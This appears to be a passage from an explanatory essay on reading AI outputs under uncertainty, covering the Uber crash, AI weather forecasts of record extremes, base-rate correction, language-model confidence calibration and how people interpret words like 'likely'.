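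| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Each time the software changed the woman's label, it discarded her earlier positions, which were evidence that she was walking across the road. If it had consistently labelled her a pedestrian, it could have used her movement to predict that she would cross, but it never gave her that label.

The software's labels included the correct one and "other", but it could not assign anyone the goal of crossing the road away from a crosswalk. The label "other" didn't help, because the software ignored unknown objects unless they were directly in the car's path. A category for the unexpected is useful only if the system responds to it cautiously.

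Uber's staff knew that people cross roads in this way, although the software's predictions did not include it. The company trained its human operators to be prepared for it, and operators told investigators that they had met such pedestrians during tests.

The car was about 48 metres away when the software first labelled her a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before impact. Within its own limits on braking, the car could have stopped in about 42 metres. The software recognised the danger only 1.2 seconds before impact, then waited one second, a delay Uber had added because it feared that false alarms would cause sudden, needless braking. After the delay, the software could brake hard only if that would prevent the collision entirely. It sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown, and the car hit her at 39 mph.

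Uber's test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and the company's records list no earlier collision with a pedestrian. By the rule of three, that record is compatible with a rate as high as one such collision in every 17,000 trips. Even this bound is too low for the software alone, because the trips were not independent tests of it. Human operators could step in, and many trips may have involved no crossing pedestrian.

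The crash had other causes besides the missing goal. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for most of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also criticised Uber for poor oversight of its operators and for switching off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during tests. In a simulation by Volvo, which made the car, that braking system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movement, though the simulation assumed perfect sensors.

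Uber later added crossing away from a crosswalk as a possible goal for pedestrians, began keeping an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and removed the one-second delay. It reported no increase in false alarms, but it was then testing at no more than 25 mph, down from 45 mph before the crash, so its report is weak evidence that the original fear of false alarms was groundless.

### Weather beyond the record

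A single crash can show that a gap was dangerous, but not how often models fail on new extremes. Weather forecasts allow a broader test, because some place in the world breaks a weather record almost every day. Physics-based models calculate the movement of the atmosphere from equations that work the same way above an old record as below it, whereas AI models learn from a few decades of past weather. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) notes that a forecast based purely on past frequencies would give zero probability to anything beyond the record. An AI model might share this weakness.

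Sun and colleagues tested this in *Can AI Weather Models Predict Out-of-Distribution Gray Swan Tropical Cyclones?* (2025). They trained one version of an AI model, FourCastNet, on all the available weather data and another on the same data with every category 3 to 5 cyclone removed. The two were similarly accurate on ordinary weather, but the second could not accurately forecast category 5 cyclones. When the researchers removed strong cyclones from only one ocean basin, the model kept some skill at forecasting them there, which suggests that it had learned from strong cyclones elsewhere.

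Zhang and colleagues (2026), whose study Van Velthoven and colleagues summarise, compared three AI models with the high-resolution physics model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. The AI models underestimated how often local records for heat, cold and wind would be broken, and by how much. Their errors were larger when the old record was broken by a wider margin. Zhang and colleagues concluded that AI weather models have a structural difficulty with unprecedented conditions.

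Two studies from October 2026 dispute that conclusion, because the three AI models each produced a single number for each place and time. Training penalised the models for squared errors, and they could minimise the expected penalty by predicting the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose there is an 80% chance of 34 °C and a 20% chance of 41 °C. The forecast would be the average, 35.4 °C. If the city's record is 40 °C, that looks safely below it, despite a one-in-five chance that the record will fall. The model may have learned about the extreme perfectly well, but the forecast doesn't show it.

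Ensemble forecasts produce dozens of possible versions of the coming weather. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared two AI ensembles, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, with the European Centre's physics-based ensemble over land in 2022. Depending on how far ahead the forecast looked, 39% to 45% of heat records were hotter than every version in the physics ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11% to 21% for WeatherGen. Someone who estimated probabilities by counting an ensemble's versions would have given the records hotter than all of them a probability of zero.

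The AI ensembles also did better than the physics ensemble when Wessel and colleagues checked the forecasts against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, but by a smaller margin. About half of the station records were hotter than every version in the AI ensembles, compared with 62% to 63% for the physics ensemble. Some misses are expected because a forecast covers a whole grid cell and a thermometer measures one point. A town that planned only for the hottest version would still have been unprepared for many of its records.

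Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI ensembles on weather from 2022. The AI ensembles beat the physics ensemble on heat and cold records at almost every range, but results for wind were mixed. For heat, their advantage grew as the threshold moved further beyond the old record. The results for the most extreme heat, more than two local standard deviations beyond the record, are based on only 28 cases. Much of the improvement came from assigning lower probabilities to records that did not happen. At that extreme threshold, WeatherNext 2 scored 61% better than the physics ensemble over all cases, but 18% worse in the 28 cases where the extreme heat occurred.

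AI models have had more trouble forecasting the strength of storms than their location. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues examined 178 tropical cyclones in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026). In 2025, FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, forecast location better than the physics ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms they could compare. But FGN tended to underestimate the strongest winds, while the physics ensemble's average error stayed within 10%. One likely reason is that ERA5, the reconstruction of past weather these models mainly trained on, also underestimates the peak winds of cyclones.

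The choice of reference data can change which forecasts score better. ERA5 contains about 623,000 cases of record heat in 2022 and another standard dataset about 796,000, but only 317,000 appear in both. When Wessel and colleagues switched to ERA5, the AI ensembles lost most of their lead and fell behind on some measures. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) adds that studies differ in the models they compare and what they count as extreme. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) recalibrated single-number forecasts in the same way before comparing them. The AI forecasts then carried the most information about extremes in most settings, including at record thresholds.

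These results are compatible with the experiment on removed cyclones, because a new record in London may resemble weather from Madrid in the training data. A model trained on past weather can therefore give weight to a new local extreme, but the failure without strong cyclones is a reason for caution about events unlike anything in its data. Forecasters have to check each quantity separately, and so far the AI ensembles have done better on heat than on the peak winds of cyclones.

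### Acting without a complete list

If people must take account of outcomes that no model lists, it seems they could never stop, because someone can always imagine another disaster. The law professor Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strong precautionary principle paralyses people because it forbids every option, including doing nothing. A clinic that rejects a screening tool because it might fail in some unknown way may miss patients the tool would have found.

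Weighing possibilities by how much harm they would do rules out most of them, since a misspelt name on a discharge letter doesn't justify a second examination. But considering severity alone makes the problem worse for the gravest outcomes. If a disaster would be a million times as bad as the precaution against it, the precaution is worth taking whenever the chance of disaster is above about one in a million, and almost nobody can show that the chance of an imagined disaster is lower than that.

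So people also need to bound the rate, which they can do by combining the rule of three with the decision threshold. If the threshold for a given failure is 1%, about 300 relevant trials without that failure are enough to set it aside. If the threshold is 0.1%, it takes about 3,000. If it is one in a million, it takes about 3 million, which no hospital will ever run. For such outcomes, people have to argue from how the system is built. For example, a chatbot with no connection to the pharmacy cannot dispense the wrong drug by itself, whatever it outputs.

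Kaplan and Garrick's last entry suggests reserving some probability for unlisted outcomes. In 1953 the statistician I. J. Good, building on an idea of Alan Turing's, published a way to estimate how much. The chance that the next case will be of a new kind is roughly the share of past cases whose kind has appeared exactly once. If 20 of a hospital's 1,000 past patients each had a diagnosis that no other patient had, the chance that the next patient brings a new diagnosis is about 2%. This estimate works only while patients keep coming from the same population. The reserved probability doesn't show which disease a doctor should look for, but it can justify general precautions, such as having a second person read unusual scans or making a car slow down for objects it cannot identify.

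Researchers can also shrink the reserve by searching for plausible outcomes that have not happened yet. Hurricane Fiona moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) used an AI weather model to find small changes to Fiona's starting conditions that made the simulated storm turn west, as Hurricane Sandy did in 2012. Its central pressure was more than 20 hectopascals lower than Sandy's. Emergency planners could add such a storm to their list, although its details are uncertain because the model is too coarse to represent a hurricane's core.

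The most workable reply is to require action on a bare possibility only when the outcome is grave and someone has named in advance both the outcome and the evidence that would trigger a response. This rule stops people from inventing disasters without limit, but it doesn't cover disasters nobody has named, so the reserve is still necessary.

OpenAI followed such a rule in August 2026. Under its Preparedness Framework, a model has a critical cyber capability if, for example, it can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. On 7 August, OpenAI stated in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this capability in Astra, an unreleased model, but gave no probability. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, and Axios'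 *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that development would slow until the right safeguards were in place.

On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that, after further tests, the company believed Astra did meet the threshold. In expert-led tests, the model had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI still planned to release Astra soon, but would at first limit its most advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. The August precautions would have been reasonable even if the later tests had cleared the model, because a few weeks' delay does little harm compared with attacks on many critical systems. But the framework is an internal policy, as Fortune (2026) notes, so the company that wanted to release the model also decided when its safeguards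 were good enough.

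## How a probability about one case should be read

OpenAI acted on a possibility without putting a number on it. More often a screen shows a number, such as a 60% chance that a patient has a disease, and a doctor has to decide what it means for that patient. Statisticians usually treat the number as evidence to combine with whatever else she knows. Some scholars of the professions object that part of her doubt can't be expressed as a percentage. Writers on intelligence and war ask what assumptions produced the number and whether those assumptions hold in the case at hand.

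### Correcting a score for a new base rate

Suppose developers trained a model on patients of whom 20% had the disease, and a hospital where only 5% of patients have it starts using the model. Probabilities that were calibrated for the first group will be too high for the second. The hospital can correct them using odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

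corrected odds = odds of the score × (new prior odds / old prior odds).

The prior odds are the odds of disease before anyone looks at the patient's image, and they come from the base rate. They were 0.2/0.8, or 0.25, in the training data and are 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053, at the hospital. A score of 60% is equivalent to odds of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. Adjusting for the hospital's lower base rate gives odds of 1.5 × (0.053/0.25), or about 0.32, which is a probability of 0.32/1.32, or 24%.

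This is another form of Bayes' rule. Dividing 1.5 by the old prior odds of 0.25 gives a likelihood ratio of 6, which means that images like this one are six times as common among people with the disease as among people without it. This ratio measures the evidence from the image alone, so the hospital keeps it and replaces only the base rate.

Hospitals often don't know their base rate exactly. If it is somewhere between 2% and 10%, a 60% score could correspond to a probability anywhere from 11% to 40%. The share of people the system flags is a poor estimate of the base rate. The screening system described earlier flagged 5.85% of people when only 1% had the condition. Someone who knows that it flags 90% of affected people and 5% of unaffected people can calculate the base rate from the share flagged: (5.85 − 5)/(90 − 5) = 1%.

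The correction assumes that people with the disease look the same to the model in both places, and that people without it do too. It fails if the hospital catches the disease at an earlier stage or uses a different scanner. It also fails if the model already uses whatever makes the base rate differ. Suppose the risk is 36% for older people and 4% for younger people. Training data with equal numbers of each would have a base rate of 20%, while a clinic where about 3% of patients are older would have a base rate of 5%. If the model uses age, its 36% for an older patient is right in both places, but the correction would cut it to 11%. The clinic can find out which figure is better by comparing both with its own patients' outcomes.

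### Adding what the doctor knows

The doctor may also know about a symptom that the model did not use. If the symptom is three times as common among people with the disease as among people without it, she can multiply the corrected odds of 0.32 by 3, which raises the probability from 24% to about 49%. But if the model had read about the symptom in the referral letter, she would be counting it twice.

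Partial overlap is harder to spot. For example, the symptom might be pain, which might come mostly from large lesions that the image already shows. She then needs to compare how common pain is among people with and without the disease who have the same score. If it is only 1.5 times as common among those with the disease, the probability rises to 32% rather than 49%. She can't judge the overlap without knowing what information the model received.

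Some facts are decisive enough to replace the model's figure. In 1954, the psychologist Paul Meehl gave the example of a formula that predicts a man will go to the cinema tonight. Anyone who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction. Facts like this are rare, so a doctor who finds one in half of their patients is probably overriding the model without good reason.

### Which group the number describes

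Even a well-calibrated probability describes a group. Suppose 100 patients each have a score of 70%, and 70 of them are ill. Suppose also that 50 of the 100 smoke, and 45 of those smokers are ill. A doctor could tell one of the smokers that her chance of being ill is 70% or that it is 90%, and both figures would be accurate, because each is the rate of illness in a group she belongs to. John Venn described this problem in 1866, and philosophers now call it the reference class problem.

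Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest group for which reliable statistics exist. But groups quickly become too small for reliable statistics as more facts are used to define them. Ten yes-or-no facts divide patients into 1,024 groups, so records on 100,000 patients would give an average of about 98 per group. Twenty facts make about a million groups, and the average falls to about 0.1. A patient can also belong to two narrow groups whose statistics conflict. For example, a hospital may have good statistics on smokers and on marathon runners but none on people who are both.

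Developers can reduce the problem by checking calibration separately in many overlapping groups, which would reveal the split between smokers and non-smokers if the data included smoking status. The doctor can also check whether the choice of group affects the decision. With a decision threshold of 5%, it doesn't, because 50%, 70% and 90% are all well above the threshold.

The number may also express its developers' beliefs rather than a frequency. In *On the Meaning of Uncertainty for Ethical AI*, Bird, Williamson and Leonelli (2023) consider one neural network fitted in two ways. If the developers choose the settings that best match the data, its probabilities estimate how often each outcome occurs among people with identical recorded features. If they start with beliefs about the settings and update those with data, the probabilities express their own uncertainty. A user who acts on such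 a probability is adopting the developers' beliefs, so Bird and colleagues argue that the developers must understand the judgments behind it and be able to explain them, but doubt that anyone can do this fully for a complex system.

A hospital can check both kinds of probability the same way, by counting outcomes. The distinction matters more when there are few comparable cases to count. Bird and colleagues' main example is the set of competing models that were used to advise the UK government on the spread of Omicron in December 2021.

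### Equally accurate models that disagree

Two models can be equally accurate and still disagree about a particular person, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. For example, two models that each mislabel 300 of 1,000 defendants are both 70% accurate, but if they mislabel entirely different people, they disagree about 600 of the 1,000.

Marx, Calmon and Ustun measured this in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2020), using records of American defendants that the news organisation ProPublica collected to study a commercial risk score. One model was only 1% less accurate than the best model but gave the opposite prediction for more than 17% of people. Across all models within that margin, the prediction for 44% of people depended on which model was used.

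Different models can also give the same patient different probabilities. *Consistency of variety of machine learning and statistical models in predicting clinical risks of individual patients* (Li, Sperrin and colleagues, 2020) compared models of cardiovascular risk on the records of 3.6 million English patients. The models ranked patients about equally well, but patients with a risk of about 10% under QRISK3 had risks of 2.9% to 9.2% under one machine-learning model and 2.4% to 7.2% under another. Part of this gap came from a correctable mistake in some models, which treated patients who had left the records early as if they had stayed healthy.

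Data can settle some of these disagreements. Suppose one model gives 500 defendants an average risk of 60% and another gives the same people 40%. If 210 of them (42%) reoffend, the first model's estimates are too high for this group, and its developers can lower them. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein showed in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2023) that repeating this step improves the models and, with enough data, brings them close to agreement about almost everyone. Disagreements about groups too small to test will remain. If the models' estimates for a defendant still fall on both sides of the decision threshold, the judge should see the whole range, because a single figure would hide that an equally good model supports the opposite decision.

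### What a language model's confidence is worth

When a chatbot writes that it is 90% sure, it produces that figure in the same way as the rest of its answer. Someone has to check such figures against results, as with any other score.

*VIALS* (Lau, Udumulla and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models on 161 questions about images that biologists use at work, such as gel blots, cell counts and maps of DNA. Specialists wrote the questions, and other specialists answered them independently, taking 16 minutes on average. The two best models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.7 Flash, answered 26.5% correctly.

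The team also asked the models to rate their confidence from 1 to 5, where 4 meant "likely correct". No model was right more than 30% of the time when it gave a rating of 4 or 5. Gemini 3.7 Flash and Mistral Medium 3.5 gave those ratings to more than 96% of their answers, so their ratings hardly distinguished one answer from another. Seven models gave enough lower ratings for a comparison, and their answers rated 4 or 5 were about 6 to 20 percentage points more accurate than the rest. Those models' ratings gave some indication of which answers were more likely to be right, but greatly overstated how likely.

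A laboratory could use such ratings if it counted how often answers with each rating were correct and used that figure in place of the rating's stated meaning. On these images, answers rated "likely correct" were right at most 30% of the time. That figure applies only to the kind of task tested, in which each model viewed the image once, without tools. In a separate test, models could write code to crop, enlarge and measure the images, and the best reached about 66% accuracy while processing 139 times as much text. Anyone using that system would have to measure its calibration separately.

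### Agreement among repeated answers

Users can also ask a model the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues developed a version of this in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024). They drew several answers to each question, used a language model to group the answers that meant the same thing, and calculated

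entropy = −Σ s_c × ln(s_c),

where s_c is the share of answers in group c. If ten answers all name the same drug, the entropy is 0. If seven name one drug, two name another and one names a third, it is about 0.80. Ten different drugs give 2.30. Averaged over many combinations of models and tasks, this measure separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUC of about 0.79, compared with about 0.69 for a version that did not group answers by meaning.

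High entropy is a useful warning because a model that is making up an answer will often make up a different one next time. Low entropy is weaker evidence that an answer is right, since a model that learned something false may repeat it every time. Farquhar and colleagues say their method doesn't catch such errors.

Repeated failure on the same question was common in the results of Lau and colleagues. If every attempt at every question had an independent 26.5% chance of success, a model would get at least one of three attempts right on 60% of the questions. The best model did so on only about 40%, so it failed all three attempts on about 60%. Asking a different model may not help much either. On one question about protein levels, four of the ten models made the same mistake, reporting a tie between two samples when one was 5% higher.

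Agreement also depends on the temperature setting. In the earlier three-word example, three separate draws all give the most likely word 29% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 64% of the time at 0.5. Disagreement is a good reason to check an answer. Before users rely on agreement, someone needs to measure how often matching answers to that kind of question are correct.

### When the doubt is about interpretation

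All these methods assume a question with a definite answer. *Beyond Quantification* (Delacroix, Robinson and colleagues, 2025) argues that professionals often face other kinds of questions. A doctor can reasonably speak of a 70% chance of bacterial infection. But when a patient keeps coming back with vague, changing complaints that may be signs of domestic abuse, the doctor has to decide how to interpret symptoms that trauma may have affected, whether to ask directly, and what to record.

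Delacroix and colleagues use the term "hermeneutic uncertainty" for uncertainty that remains because people can legitimately understand the same situation in several ways, and more data would not settle which is right. They distinguish it from Knight's uncertainty, where nobody can calculate the probabilities. With hermeneutic uncertainty, the question is whether a probability is a suitable way to frame the judgment at all.

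Some fear that doctors who see only probabilities will become worse at noticing everything else. *Human-AI Co-Interpretation for Responsible AI* (2026) raises a related concern, that users may not realise that an unhedged answer still needs interpreting. Elliott (2025), in *Deploying AI in Uncertain Environments*, goes further and treats uncertainty as a valuable part of human judgment in public services, where reducing it may be undesirable.

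Delacroix and colleagues would have the system suggest that the doctor consider family dynamics and give the patient more time to talk. Doctors, ethicists and patient advocates would decide together when such messages should appear and how to word them. In an interview with Flynn (2026) in *Beyond Quantification*, Delacroix imagines a GP reporting that an answer was dangerous because it left out key diagnostic tools. The GP would then work out with other GPs how the system should indicate that an answer is incomplete.

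A statistician could reply that "this patient's partner is hurting her" is a claim about the world, and that a probability can express how strongly the doctor believes it. Bird and colleagues take this view of probability from the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti. Decision analysts consider a claim precise enough if it passes a clarity test, which requires that someone who knew every fact, past and future, could say whether the claim was true. The claim about the partner passes once the doctor has defined "hurting". "It is appropriate to record the suspicion" does not pass, but the statistician would treat recording it as an action and compare its consequences with those of doing nothing. If failing to ask an abused patient about abuse is nine times as bad as asking a patient who isn't being abused, the doctor should ask whenever the chance of abuse is above 10%. At 30%, the doctor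 should therefore ask, in private.

This reply leaves a lot of work to the doctor, as the decision about the record shows. The threshold formula assumes that acting on a correct suspicion does no harm. But if the patient's partner can read the record, a note may do the most harm when the suspicion is right. The statistician can fix the calculation by adding this outcome, with its probability and harm, but only once someone understands the patient's situation well enough to think of it.

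Surveying doctors would not settle whether the suspicion should go in the record. If 600 of 1,000 doctors said it should, the survey would have a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. Asking 10,000 would cut the margin to about 1 point but would not show whether the majority was right. The reason, according to *On the evolution of the concept of probability* (2026), is that probability works well for claims with a clear meaning but cannot resolve vagueness in the claims themselves.

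Both sides can therefore accept a percentage for the infection and agree that data alone don't determine what a doctor should value. But the statistician treats defining the question as a step to finish before calculating, while Delacroix and colleagues think it continues throughout the case and that showing a number on the screen may end it too early. Experiments could test whether numbers have this effect, but Delacroix and colleagues support the claim mainly with examples.

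Their proposed message also depends on an unstated number, because a system that suggests thinking about family dynamics for only some patients is applying a cut-off. The doctors who design the message will need to know how many abused patients it misses and how many others it flags, so they will still rely on the counting that the message was meant to go beyond.

### Assumptions and fit in intelligence and war

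Pfaff (2026), in the US Army War College monograph *Fighting with Data*, accepts that past accuracy is a reasonable basis for trusting a system that identifies tanks, because soldiers can inspect the sensor data and find the system's mistakes. But a commander may have to act on a proposed plan, or an assessment of what the enemy intends, before anyone can check it. Even the result may not show whether it was sound, since the best available plan may fail and one based on a coincidence in the data may succeed.

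Pfaff's *From Reliability to Fit* (2026) borrows the economists John Kay and Mervyn King's distinction between puzzles, which have a right answer that more data can help find, and mysteries, which have no objectively correct answer. For mysteries, Pfaff proposes asking whether the whole arrangement of people, machines and procedures fits its environment. The arrangement has representational fit if it detects the relevant facts and presents them clearly, inferential fit if it produces plausible explanations suited to the context, and adaptive fit if its decisions are timely and people revise their understanding when they see the results. Commanders would assess all three repeatedly so that they notice when the system's picture begins to diverge from events.

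Pfaff is right that a system's good record can hide bad reasons for its answers. His example is a classifier that told huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. The researchers who built it chose the training pictures to produce this flaw, so the example shows how the problem can arise but not how often it does. A real target classifier that had learned to recognise the terrain instead of the targets could have an excellent record until the army moved to different terrain.

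His contrast between checkable and uncheckable outputs is too sharp. Researchers can judge forecasts by scoring many of them together, even though nobody can know in advance whether any one of them will come true. Mandel and Barnes did this in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (2014) with 1,514 forecasts by Canadian government analysts. They found that the forecasts were well calibrated but tended to be somewhat too cautious. An analyst can often replace a question about enemy intent with several that can be checked later, such as whether artillery will cross a certain river within 48 hours. Comparing a plan with the ones nobody tried is much harder. Judging fit also requires a record, because commanders learn about it over repeated cycles and would have little evidence of it before the first battle.

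Pfaff suggests finding out whether a system calculated a figure or generated it as likely text. He says Donovan, a planning assistant from Scale AI, lacks computational and geospatial capabilities, so any answer it gave about how fast a unit could cross some terrain would be a guess.

*Understanding AI-Enabled Outputs* (2026), a primer for intelligence analysts, similarly separates outputs that an analyst could have produced more slowly, such as a sorted pile of documents, from those no analyst could have produced alone. An analyst can check a sample of the sorted documents by hand, but can't directly check a pattern that only the machine can find. The primer also separates estimates based on past data from predictions based on a mechanism. Suppose an analyst has records of convoys of 5 to 20 trucks. Estimating the speed of a 12-truck convoy is interpolation, and estimating it for 200 trucks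 is extrapolation, which is riskier. A prediction that the convoy will stop after 400 kilometres because it will run out of fuel is based on a mechanism, and the analyst can check the size of the tanks.

Intelligence Community Directive 203, which American intelligence analysts follow, defines "likely" as 55% to 80% and separates an event's likelihood from the analyst's confidence in the judgment, which depends on the quality of the evidence. AI outputs often merge the two. A 60% based on a single doubtful source looks the same on a screen as a 60% based on thousands of similar cases, but the first might change completely after one phone call, while the second probably would not.

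Just Security's *The Machine Got it Wrong?* asks soldiers to consider the uncertainties, assumptions and biases in each output. An infrared image does not show colour, which creates uncertainty if colour would distinguish a civilian vehicle from a military one. A rule that marks any aircraft approaching at more than 300 knots as a possible threat contains an assumption. In a conventional system, someone wrote that rule and others can read it, but a learned model may pick it up from examples without anyone stating it. A system that treats carrying a gun as the sign of a threat will be biased against farmers who carry guns to protect their livestock.

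The methods for correcting a score can handle some of these problems. If 99 of every 100 aircraft that trigger the 300-knot rule are airliners, a red marker means a 1% chance of a threat. But the article gives an example where a new base rate would not be enough. According to reports it cites, systems used in Gaza treat regularly changing phone numbers as one sign that a person is a combatant, although civilians there often change numbers because they have lost their phones or service in the war. Suppose that in peacetime 30% of combatants and 3% of civilians change numbers, so that a change multiplies the odds by 10. If the war raises the civilian figure to 30%, a change no longer affects the odds. Correcting only the base rate would leave the factor of 10 in place, so someone also has to know why people are changing their numbers.

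The article also argues that AI systems do not fail, because they produce what their code and data lead them to produce, and only humans can break the law. This makes sense as a claim about responsibility, but it doesn't help with judging outputs, since an auditor has to count "adult with a gun" as an error when the person was a child with a stick. The article acknowledges that a soldier who couldn't have known about a hidden assumption can't be fully to blame, and that researchers have yet to work out how people under pressure should take account of all this.

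The way experts present an output can also make its assumptions easier or harder to see. *Why human expertise still matters in the age of AI certainty* (Cambridge Judge Business School, 2026) describes research on two American planning bodies that used the same program, UrbanSim, to simulate how cities would change over 20 years. Planners at one showed detailed 3D scenes and spoke of what "will happen". Their audiences came to treat the simulation as reality and saw little need for the planners. Planners at the other used ordinary, less detailed charts, and their audiences kept the model separate from the real future. The researchers drew on 110 interviews and more than 72 hours of observation, but they studied only two organisations and focused on the planners' authority, not on whether the plans were better. The second group also limited the public's part in the modelling, so its approach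 may have left outsiders with less to question.

### From an 80% prediction to a verdict

Courts often have to decide yes or no under uncertainty. In an English or American civil case, a claimant generally wins if the claim is more likely true than not, and then usually receives full damages. Suppose a calibrated model gives an 80% chance that a driver is liable for £100,000. If a court ordered full payment in 100 such cases, about 20 of the drivers would be paying for harm they weren't liable for.

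The court could instead make each driver pay £80,000. Then 80 claimants would receive £20,000 too little, and 20 drivers would pay £80,000 too much. The errors would total £3.2 million, compared with £2 million under the all-or-nothing rule, but that £2 million would fall entirely on 20 people. If the errors are squared, so that large ones count for more, sharing the damages does better. The 80% probability doesn't determine which kind of error the court should avoid.

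The court also needs to know what the 80% refers to. A claimant may have to prove both that the driver was careless and that the carelessness caused the injury. If each has a 70% chance of being true, and they are independent, the chance that both are true is 49%. The court would then find the driver liable if it considered each point separately, but not if it considered the claim as a whole.

A model trained on past judgments predicts what courts would decide, and it could give 80% for two different reasons. The facts may be in doubt, in which case another witness might help. Or everyone may agree on the facts, but one judge in five would interpret "reasonable care" differently, and more evidence would not settle that disagreement. The judge has to decide what the standard requires and give reasons based on this driver's conduct, not on how other judges would be expected to vote. If judges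 just followed the predictions, later models would learn from those rulings and appear more accurate, even though the rulings might be no better.

Philosophers of law have another objection to verdicts based on numbers alone. In *The Probable and the Provable* (1977), L. Jonathan Cohen imagined a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom only 499 had paid. With no other evidence, the chance that any one spectator had not paid is 50.1%. The organisers could apparently sue all 1,000 and win every case, including those against the 499 who had paid. This seems wrong, and one explanation is that the evidence against each spectator would be the same whether or not that person had paid.

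An 80% prediction based on skid marks and witness statements is less open to this objection, because it would change if the accident had happened differently. One based on the driver's age and postcode would be the same however carefully he had driven.

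## Experiments on how people understand stated confidence

A court that receives an 80% prediction needs to know what the 80% refers to, as does anyone who reads a statement of confidence. Researchers have tested how people interpret such statements. Much of this work concerns words such as "likely", which chatbots often use instead of numbers.

### Words of estimative probability

In 1951, American intelligence analysts reported a "serious possibility" that the Soviet Union would attack Yugoslavia within the year. Sherman Kent, who helped run the office that published the report, took this to mean about a 65% chance. The board members he asked gave figures from 20% to 80%, according to the web chapter *Words of estimative probability*.

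In *Words of Estimative Probability*, an essay for the CIA's journal, Kent (1964) argued that analysts should use a few expressions of probability consistently. On his scale, which Econlib (2015) reproduces, "probable" means 75%, give or take about 12 points, and "chances about even" means 50%, give or take about 10. According to the CIA's introduction to the essay, his efforts to quantify such judgments did not prevail. A later survey by Wark, in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, found general agreement on the meaning of "probable" and some of its equivalents, but much disagreement on other terms.

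Official scales now exist, but they conflict. The American intelligence directive described earlier defines "likely" as 55% to 80%, while the United Nations' climate panel, the IPCC, defines it as 66% to 100%. An 85% chance is therefore "likely" in a climate report but not in an intelligence report.

Publishing definitions of probability words doesn't ensure that readers use them. In 2009, Budescu, Broomell and Por gave volunteers sentences from an IPCC report that contained such words. Even readers who had the IPCC's table of definitions tended to interpret the words as probabilities closer to 50% than the table did. Printing the numerical range next to the word brought their answers closer to the official meaning.

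"Possible" is especially vague. According to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), people use it for probabilities from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. In experiments the same review describes, people read a probability word as a higher number when the event was common than when it was rare. When events were equally common, people gave the word a higher number for those with worse consequences. A patient told that a stroke is "possible" may therefore imagine a higher chance than one told that a rash is "possible", even if the writer meant the same chance for both.

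### What "likely" means to a model and to its reader

Tang, Shen and Kejriwal compared people with language models in *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (*npj Complexity*, 2026). They asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4, LLaMA models and ERNIE-4.0 to put a percentage on each of 17 phrases expressing uncertainty. The phrases appeared in dozens of contexts, including short sentences, longer passages and Chinese translations. Ballon describes the work for the researchers' institute in *When "Probably" Isn't Enough*.

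The models' figures differed significantly from people's for 13 of the 17 phrases. People took "likely" to mean about two-thirds, while GPT-4's figure was often near four-fifths. A patient who requires at least a 70% chance that a treatment will work might refuse it after reading "likely", even though GPT-4's figure for the word would be well above her threshold. People and models agreed closely on extreme phrases such as "almost certain". In several cases, GPT-3.5 matched people better than the newer GPT-4 did.

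The count of 13 doesn't show that the differences are large, because a big enough sample can make even a small difference statistically significant. The models are also several generations old. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, tested 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 as well as small open models. They asked each model ten times to give each of 11 expressions a number from 0 to 100. They compared the answers with averages that Mosteller and Youtz had compiled from 20 studies of people.

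Taken together, the models ranked the expressions in the same order as people did and gave almost the same values for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". They rated the other expressions somewhat higher than people did. The largest gap was for "possible", which the models rated at about 51 and people at 37.

Petridis and colleagues also checked whether each model was consistent with itself. They gave it a number, asked for a matching word, then separately asked what number that word meant. GPT-5.5's answer differed from the original number by 4.5 points on average. Llama3-8B, a small model, was off by 27.7 points, which is worse than the average error of 25 it would have had by answering "50" every time.

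Petridis and colleagues describe the match between models and people as close, whereas Kejriwal's team emphasises the mismatch. They tested different models, and Kejriwal's team placed the phrases in sentences while Petridis and colleagues presented them alone. But in both studies, the models tended to give "likely" a higher number than people did. If a model's answers use "likely" for that same higher number, readers will underestimate the probability, and a patient told that side effects are "likely" would be too reassured.

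Asking a model what percentage "likely" means doesn't show how often the things it calls likely are true. Suppose it answers 80%, but only 60% of them are true. A reader who takes "likely" to mean 65% would then be closer to the actual rate than the model is.

Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, compiled a table of 115 expressions and the probabilities people attach to them, with an average of 336 ratings per expression. They then had GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 answer questions using such expressions, and scored each answer by the probability people attach to the expression it used. In seven of eight combinations of model and question set, these scores separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance. The exception was GPT-4o on school mathematics, where they did worse than chance.

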